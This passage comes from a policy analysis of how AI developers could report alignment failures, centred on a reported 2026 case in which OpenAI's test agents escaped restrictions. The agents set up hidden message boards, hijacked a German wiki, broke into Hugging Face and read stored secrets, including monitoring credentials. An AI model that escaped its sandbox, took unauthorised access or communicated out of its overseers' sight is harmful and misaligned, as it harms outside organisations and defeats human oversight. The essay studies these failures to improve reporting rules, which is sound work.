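After both corrections, the count would not have passed the usual 5% standard, even with the lower baseline. The common drug-safety threshold also requires three cases, and there were arguably only two.

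Nobody outside OpenAI knew which baseline was right, and probably nobody inside did either. In September, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* quoted OpenAI as saying that its wider review of agent activity was still under way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes 44 incidents that METR had documented at major developers, in which agents defied their users, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such events systematically. This would help establish a baseline if companies also recorded how much their agents were running.

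The count of three events was also far from complete. During the spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as another message board. By 19 June the site's administrator was deleting their pages, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. Someone outside OpenAI had therefore noticed the agents' activity eight days before the June alert, but probably could not tell whose agents they were. OpenAI's officials learned of the takeover only weeks before the news broke on 4 September, according to Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

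A test applied in June could not have used incidents that were found only later. Reuters cites a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI who counted 18 other undisclosed sites that the agents had used between May and July. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September (Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*) and another four in October, two of which it rated critical (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

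Comparing a developer with its own past can make a dangerous situation look normal if the past was bad enough. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, but it doesn't give the period or the number of tests. If those 80 cases had been spread evenly over a year, and staff had noticed each one at the time, OpenAI would have expected about ten in six weeks, and three would have looked low.

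OpenAI had better data than a list of incidents, because it could search the agents' written reasoning throughout training. After the breach, it did so and found that probing of systems outside the assigned task had become more frequent during one of the training runs behind the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as passing data to agents that shouldn't have it, rose sharply. OpenAI would have needed to count these cases separately to detect the change.

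This is the best evidence that signal detection could have given an early warning in this case, but it is retrospective. OpenAI improved its searches using what it learned from the breach, and an analyst in May might not have chosen to track the same behaviours.

### How much of this is hindsight?

The three warnings stand out because we now know what followed. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline makes the stronger claim that the signals could have prevented the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them. California's attorney general goes further in a lawsuit filed on 16 November, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

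Judging the 27 June decision fairly requires knowing how many similar alerts OpenAI had received and how many led to no break-in. OpenAI has published neither number. If one alert in ten led to a break-in, the 10% chance was well above the 1% in the earlier example, and letting the test continue was a bad decision. If it was one in 1,000, the chance was 0.1%, and stopping for every such alert would have cost more than it saved.

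OpenAI's lack of hindsight is only a partial excuse, however. SolarWinds had investigated its two warnings without finding their cause, but OpenAI's responders found the cause on 27 June. They knew that OpenAI's own agents were using an improvised channel to move through the network. Even without knowing about Hugging Face, they could see that the agents had gone beyond their task. It was harder to judge how much this mattered.

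Judging the discovery of 5 July requires even less hindsight, because OpenAI recognised a serious compromise and responded within a day. Its mistake, if it made one, was to treat the compromise mainly as a software flaw. It told the supplier about the flaw on 6 July, blocked the route the agents had used and resumed the tests the next day. This might have been enough if the flaw had been the whole problem. But the research model had trained while the message board and the forbidden internet access were available, and its training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they were not supposed to touch. On 8 July, agents found another way out and started a new message board.

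OpenAI later drew a similar distinction. eSecurity Planet reports that it treated the Hugging Face breach as a traditional security incident and disclosed it within a day of linking its agents to the breach, but classed the German wiki takeover as misalignment. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, says that OpenAI confirmed the takeover only after Reuters had reported it, and notes that the two episodes unfolded in much the same way. A company with a well-practised procedure for security flaws and none for alignment failures will tend to fix the flaw and restart the agents.

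### Would a report have changed anything?

A report would first have had to arrive in time. The table applies existing deadlines to the three dates and assumes, generously, that OpenAI decided each event was reportable on the same day it noticed the event. New York's deadline was not yet in force.

| Deadline | Noticed on 26 May | Noticed on 27 June | Noticed on 5 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York) | 29 May | 30 June | 8 July |
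| Five days (EU Code of Practice, for serious cybersecurity breaches) | 31 May | 2 July | 10 July |
| 15 days (California; US drug trials) | 10 June | 12 July | 20 July |

The agents first compromised Hugging Face on 11 July. California allows 15 days to report, so a report of the June alert could legally have arrived the day after that compromise, and a report of the compromise itself could have arrived after OpenAI had worked out what its agents had done. The EU's deadline would have been early enough in both cases, but The Next Web points out that the EU's rules may not apply to a model that never went on the market.

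Even a prompt report might have achieved little. It would have gone to a state emergency office, not the public, so Hugging Face might not have heard about it. The office would also have needed specialists to interpret the report and the power to make OpenAI stop, which Governor Newsom proposed only in November.

The most plausible benefit would have come from writing the report. A rule like the one for drug sponsors would have required someone at OpenAI to search for earlier events similar to the June alert. That person might have found the May sighting and told the leaders who still didn't know about the message board in July.

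A report on file might also have shortened the week in which OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and an official who had read about agents escaping at OpenAI could have asked that day whether they were responsible. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July. In the meantime, its agents had broken further into the company's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

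Only OpenAI could have decided to stop the agents before 11 July. The company says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI built the system after studying this incident, and a page alone would not have stopped the agents. On 27 June the alert worked and people investigated it, but the test continued.

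OpenAI's new procedure addresses that weakness more directly. The company expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Under that rule, they should have paused ExploitGym on 27 June, since they had established that the alert was real. But the pause would have helped only if it lasted long enough for someone to find out why the agents were behaving this way. OpenAI halted its hacking tests after the July outage, but the agents were back on the internet a day after the tests resumed.

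## What rule would combine the two tests, and would companies follow it?

The Hugging Face case exposed a weakness in each test. The materiality test depended on the judgment of staff who had a reason to keep their tests running, and counting required a baseline rate that was unknown. A law could combine the two tests and add a short list of events that developers must report regardless of materiality or frequency. Researchers have already proposed most of the parts of such a law.

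### Ten incidents and eight questions

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, asked when a government should involve other countries in responding to an AI incident. That is a higher bar than telling a national regulator, but the design problem is much the same. They reviewed SB 53, the EU's rules and the reporting systems of other industries, considered 27 possible criteria and kept eight. An assessor works through them in order:

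1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does the law cover this kind of system?
3. Did a model help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, the assessor escalates at once, whether or not anyone has suffered harm.
4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them as a group.
5. Has it caused severe or catastrophic harm of a recognised kind?
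6. Is it spreading in a way that countries must contain together?
7. Will permanent harm in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that could recur elsewhere? If so, the assessor sends other countries an alert.

They then ran ten documented incidents through these questions, and varied the details to see where the answers changed.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Chinese-linked state hackers used Anthropic's coding tool for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
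| Thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without consent, including minors | Escalate |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded a network of AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |
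| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left about 1.5 million access tokens exposed | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with no confirmed role for AI | No action |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | No action |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | No action |

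The coding agent case is the closest of the ten to a small alignment failure, and nobody has identified the agent's operator or model. None of the ten cases happened during a developer's own testing. Gomez and colleagues also acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. The exercise is therefore weak evidence about how well the eight questions would handle an event like OpenAI's message board. It is more useful for showing how reporting rules fail, and Gomez and colleagues found four ways this happens.

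A rule that requires confirmed harm will miss a theft of model weights, because the developer can see the theft but not what the thief does next. A rule that applies to each incident separately will miss harms that build up, such as thousands of users each making a few abusive images. Legal wording can also be impossible to apply quickly. One example is the EU's phrase about infringing obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights", and California's "materially increased catastrophic risk" seems no easier to test.

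The remaining failure is that a rule based on when an incident occurred cannot be applied to conditions with no starting point. The distress among ChatGPT users did not begin on a particular day, and a model that had always told small lies about its work would also have no incident date.

Gomez and colleagues add that better triggers alone cannot fix these problems. A trigger for rising deception requires an agreed definition of deception and someone who holds the data. They find that for most kinds of incident, only the developer can see the danger before harm occurs, and the developer has the least incentive to report it. They therefore argue for compulsory reporting.

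### Two devices from finance

Financial regulators have already had to decide when several small failures amount to a large one. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act covers computer failures at banks, insurers and other financial firms, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets its reporting thresholds. An incident that affects critical services is "major", and so reportable, if an intruder may have caused data losses or if it meets at least two other thresholds. These include affecting more than 100,000 clients or 10% of those using the service, taking a critical service offline for more than two hours, and costing more than €100,000.

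Firms must also check every month for recurring incidents. They must treat minor incidents as one major incident if at least two occurred within six months, they have the same apparent root cause, and together they meet the usual thresholds. For example, a bank with a million customers might have three half-hour failures of its payment service, all apparently due to one faulty database. If each failure affects 40,000 different customers and costs €40,000, none is reportable alone. Together they affect 120,000 customers and cost €120,000, so the bank must report them.

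The word "apparent" lets a firm connect incidents before it has finished investigating them. Gomez and colleagues adapt the idea to AI with three kinds of shared cause: a technical one, such as the same model or dataset; a capability that appears in several models; and a common context, such as the same attacker or way of using the system.

OpenAI could have applied this kind of grouping on 27 June. Its responders traced that day's alert to the message board that another team had seen 32 days earlier, so the two events had the same apparent cause. OpenAI could have noticed this without a baseline rate. But the European rule would still not have required a report, because it depends on the total number of customers affected and euros lost, and both were very small in this case. An AI version would need a different final condition, such as two events that each weakened the developer's oversight.

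A fixed count of two would produce many false alarms if developers grouped events loosely. If a developer treated all oversight evasion as related and normally noticed one case a month, it would see two or more cases in about 98% of six-month periods. If it normally noticed one every ten months, it would see two or more in about 12% of them. A fixed count of two therefore suits rare behaviour, while common behaviour needs a threshold that depends on its usual rate.

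The other device is a tolerance threshold. The developer measures how often something normally happens and reports an abnormal change. Gomez and colleagues suggest reacting to a sudden spike, a sustained increase, or a rate that crosses a fixed limit for a particular harm. These triggers catch different changes. Suppose a model overstates its work about 50 times a week, and use stays constant. A threshold set at double the usual rate would catch a jump to 110 in one week but miss a steady 65. After eight weeks at 65, the developer would have 520 cases instead of the expected 400. If the cases were independent, chance would rarely move that total by more than about 40, so a test for sustained increases would catch the change.

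Tolerances require regular measurement, but developers have mostly published one-off studies. Gomez and colleagues also warn that unless someone standardises the categories first, each developer will in effect choose its own baseline.

### Three kinds of report

These devices fit into a rule with three kinds of report. No single proposal contains all of it.

| Report | Trigger | Older model | Who proposes something similar for AI | Suitable clock |
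|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | Any event on a short list, whatever the harm | Drug regulators' list of events that deserve attention after a single case | Gomez and colleagues; Arnold and Llerena | 24 hours from awareness, with details later |
| Cluster report | Related minor failures that together cross a threshold | Accounting and cyberattack rules on related events; drug-safety signals | Gomez and colleagues | 15 days from crossing the threshold, with a check at least monthly |
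| Periodic count | None; the developer reports all coded failures and its exposure | Drug companies' periodic reports | Arnold and Llerena, for periodic and aggregated reports | Monthly for a new model version, then quarterly |

The list of events that require immediate notice has to be short and factual. Arnold and Llerena would include model theft and loss of control even when nobody suffers harm, which matches two of the three immediate triggers in the stress test. But "loss of control" is too vague to work in the first 24 hours. A usable list would replace it with events that staff can observe, such as an agent reaching a network its developer had closed to it, entering another organisation's system without permission, or disabling a monitor. These events would count whether or not the agent meant to deceive anyone. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria partly because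 assessors can rarely establish it at the start, and they note that international health rules apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

European financial firms show that very fast notices are possible if they are brief. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), a firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must send a fuller report within 72 hours of the notice, and a final report with the root cause within a month of the fuller one. The European Commission limited the first notice to the most important information to avoid burdening staff still dealing with the failure.

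This timetable has a familiar problem, because the clock starts with the company's own judgement. If a firm takes a week to decide that an incident is major, it gets four hours from that decision and the 24-hour limit no longer applies. A factual list largely avoids this because it leaves little to decide. If reaching a forbidden network had been on such a list, OpenAI would have had to report the late-May sighting by around 27 May, about six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

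Cluster reports would be slower. If a second related failure occurred just after a monthly check, the report might not arrive for about 45 days. That delay is tolerable for a rising rate of small lies but not for an agent that is still running uncontrolled on a network, so that failure belongs on the list of failures to report immediately.

The periodic count would give regulators what they need to interpret everything else. For each model version, a developer would state how many sessions a working monitor examined, how many failures of each kind it found, how many separate causes those failures appeared to have, and whether the monitor had changed. A model version may last only a month, so developers would have to report more often than drug companies do. California could build on the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers already send the state.

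### A list that defines "unexpected"

A developer needs a way to tell whether a failure belongs in the periodic count or needs a cluster report. Drug sponsors make a similar choice by checking the investigator's brochure. AI developers could publish an equivalent with each model version, listing the misbehaviour they have observed in that version, the conditions in which it occurs and its measured rate.

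As with drugs, any behaviour missing from the list would count as unexpected, and a milder or more general entry would not cover a worse case. If the list included agents leaving notes for one another, agents passing stolen passwords in those notes would still count as unexpected.

The list would also determine which of the two financial devices to use. The developer would report a listed behaviour only if its rate rose beyond its tolerance. Two cases with the same apparent cause within six months would be enough to require a report of an unlisted behaviour that weakened oversight. This would reduce false alarms, since any behaviour that occurs every month would soon be on the list.

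Novelty alone would not be enough, because new behaviour may be harmless, and Gomez and colleagues rejected novelty as a separate criterion. Requiring that the behaviour also weakened oversight is a reasonable compromise. It also avoids judging seriousness by the damage done, which made the drug criteria hard to apply to OpenAI's first warning.

Developers would be tempted to list every possible failure. If they could list a statement as broad as the one in Anthropic's prospectus, that its safeguards may "again be circumvented", almost any failure would count as expected. The law could prevent this by accepting only entries that describe a specific behaviour with a measured rate, and by requiring developers to report an unlisted behaviour before adding it.

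### What nine industries learned

Other industries have tried many versions of these ideas. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined incident reporting in nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. Their cases are American. The study does not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits, so it is more useful for deciding how to design a reporting system than whether to have one.

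One hospital study gives a good reason to collect near misses. Of the safety incidents reported, 82% harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so a system that collected only major harm would have discarded more than 99% of the reports. Near-miss reporting is usually voluntary, and researchers broadly agree that authorities should not punish people for reporting their own near misses.

The best-known voluntary system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports from pilots and other aviation staff since 1975. NASA runs it, rather than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has uncovered hazards that no other source revealed.

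American railways copied this design, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Some later left because they thought the programme was ineffective. Confidentiality and a trusted recipient are therefore not enough if companies see no benefit in taking part.

AI looks more like rail than aviation in this respect. Wei and Heim point out that AI developers compete fiercely, are reluctant to share technical details, and have almost no unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary schemes. Voluntary reporting has had trouble in health care too, where Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that it left out incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. They recommend combining compulsory, voluntary and public reporting.

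Asking one office both to learn from failures and to punish them could cause problems. Wei and Heim found few systems that try to do both, because the threat of a fine discourages the candour that learning requires. It would make sense for developers to send their compulsory reports to a regulator, while employees send voluntary reports of near misses to a separate body with no power to penalise anyone. An engineer at OpenAI who disagreed with the decision of 27 June could then have reported it without accusing a colleague.

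### Would developers look, and classify honestly?

A company can avoid most reporting duties by not finding failures. Wei and Heim cite research showing that firms that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records of security incidents. An AI developer could similarly monitor fewer sessions or delete transcripts early.

Reporting rates instead of raw counts removes part of the reward for checking less. A developer that checks a million sessions and finds 20 failures has the same rate as one that checks 100,000 and finds two, and the periodic count would show that the second had checked far fewer sessions. Rates do not help with the immediate list, where a single discovery creates a duty to report, so a law would also need to set a minimum level of monitoring, much as Arnold and Llerena want minimum requirements for risk assessments.

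Protection from punishment would also help. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for use in court. Physicians are individuals with careers to protect, so the figure may not carry over to companies. Any protection should cover only the failures a developer reports, because extending it to failures the developer had concealed would reward concealment.

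Developers might find a failure and then classify it as minor. Car manufacturers did something like this when American safety rules were unclear about which defect documents they had to hand over. During investigations they denied that defects existed, answered questions in confusing language, or denied that the problem concerned safety. One manufacturer later recalled cars for the problem it had disputed.

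Precise exemptions can be abused too. Some US states did not require companies to report stolen data if it was encrypted, and companies used this exemption even when the thief had also taken the key. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim discuss, found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. It also found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average. Mandatory reporting can evidently change what companies do, though cyberattacks on customer data are easier to define than a model's misconduct.

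A regulator could check a developer's classifications by reviewing a random sample of the failures marked as minor. If 5% of them were misclassified, a sample of 60 would include at least one misclassified failure about 95% of the time. The check would probably miss a single misclassified failure hidden among 1,000, because the same sample would have only about a 6% chance of including it.

Other companies might report far too much, like the drug sponsors who filled the FDA's files with uninformative reports. The three-part rule limits this by sending most failures to a machine-readable table of counts and reserving written reports for clusters and listed events. Wei and Heim describe how local pesticide and nuclear systems filter reports and pass upwards only those with wider lessons. A developer's own safety team could do the same, but the regulator would then be relying on the developer's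 filter and would still need the random samples.

### Secrets and staff

Reports of alignment failures can contain commercial secrets or instructions for an attack. For example, a notice that an agent escaped through a particular software flaw is dangerous until someone fixes the flaw. Wei and Heim distinguish security weaknesses, which are risky to share, from safety hazards, which other companies need to hear about. A regulator could keep the method of escape confidential and still tell every developer that agents had begun using shared software services to leave messages for each other.

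Several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, already have a voluntary agreement to exchange sensitive information. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the agreement covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, but it is unclear exactly how companies use it. An agent that merely hid a mistake from its own developer would not fit any of those categories well.

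The lack of qualified staff is harder to solve than secrecy. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports stay with a state agency that has limited authority, society will bear the burden of reporting and get little benefit. They suggest that governments rely partly on outside auditors. Few countries are better prepared than California. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

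This is a serious objection to requiring detailed reports of every failure, but it applies less to the immediate list. An office with a handful of specialists could read a few short notices a week, though it would need investigative powers to follow them up.

### Who investigates

A developer's report contains only what the developer noticed and chose to include. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the research institute GovAI, argues that the Hugging Face breach shows why such reports are not enough. The voluntary investigations of the breach produced concrete lessons about building safer systems, but their limited scope left important questions open. Even the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

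GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of the more serious incidents and near misses. It would extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. That is broader than *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which covers only systems already in use and would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach. Developers would also have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix each failure and show that they had done so, and make their agents easier to identify. Better identification might have helped the German wiki's administrator trace the agents to OpenAI.

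The US National Transportation Safety Board is a working model. It investigates accidents but has no power to regulate, and it lets outside experts and the companies involved take part. Wei and Heim think this makes companies more willing to cooperate, partly because they gain access to the findings. But such a board can only recommend changes, so a regulator has to enforce them.

People investigating an AI failure also could not simply rely on the model's account of what happened. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results, gives them an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that no reliable method exists to minimise this. Preserved logs, especially those the model cannot alter, are therefore more valuable than any explanation it gives afterwards.

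### Models that nobody monitors

All three kinds of report assume that a developer can see what its model does. But the developer of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can copy and run, has no logs, monitor or session count for downloaded copies. Matias and Zhang consider this a major gap in New York's law, which regulates developers of the largest models. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that copies itself from one device to another, and that the worm could change its strategy as it spread.

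Matias and Zhang would judge risk by how autonomously a system acts, which tools it has and where people use it, rather than by the computing power used in training. They would also share the duty to report among everyone who supplies or runs the system. Pesticide safety works roughly this way. Farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres submit reports because the manufacturer cannot see what happens in the fields.

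A company that runs an open model for its customers could meet much the same duties as a frontier developer, because it has logs. A small business running an open model on its own computers probably could not meet them, and criminals would not try to. For those uses, regulators would depend on reports from victims. They would seldom know how much the models were used, just as drug regulators seldom know how many people took a drug.
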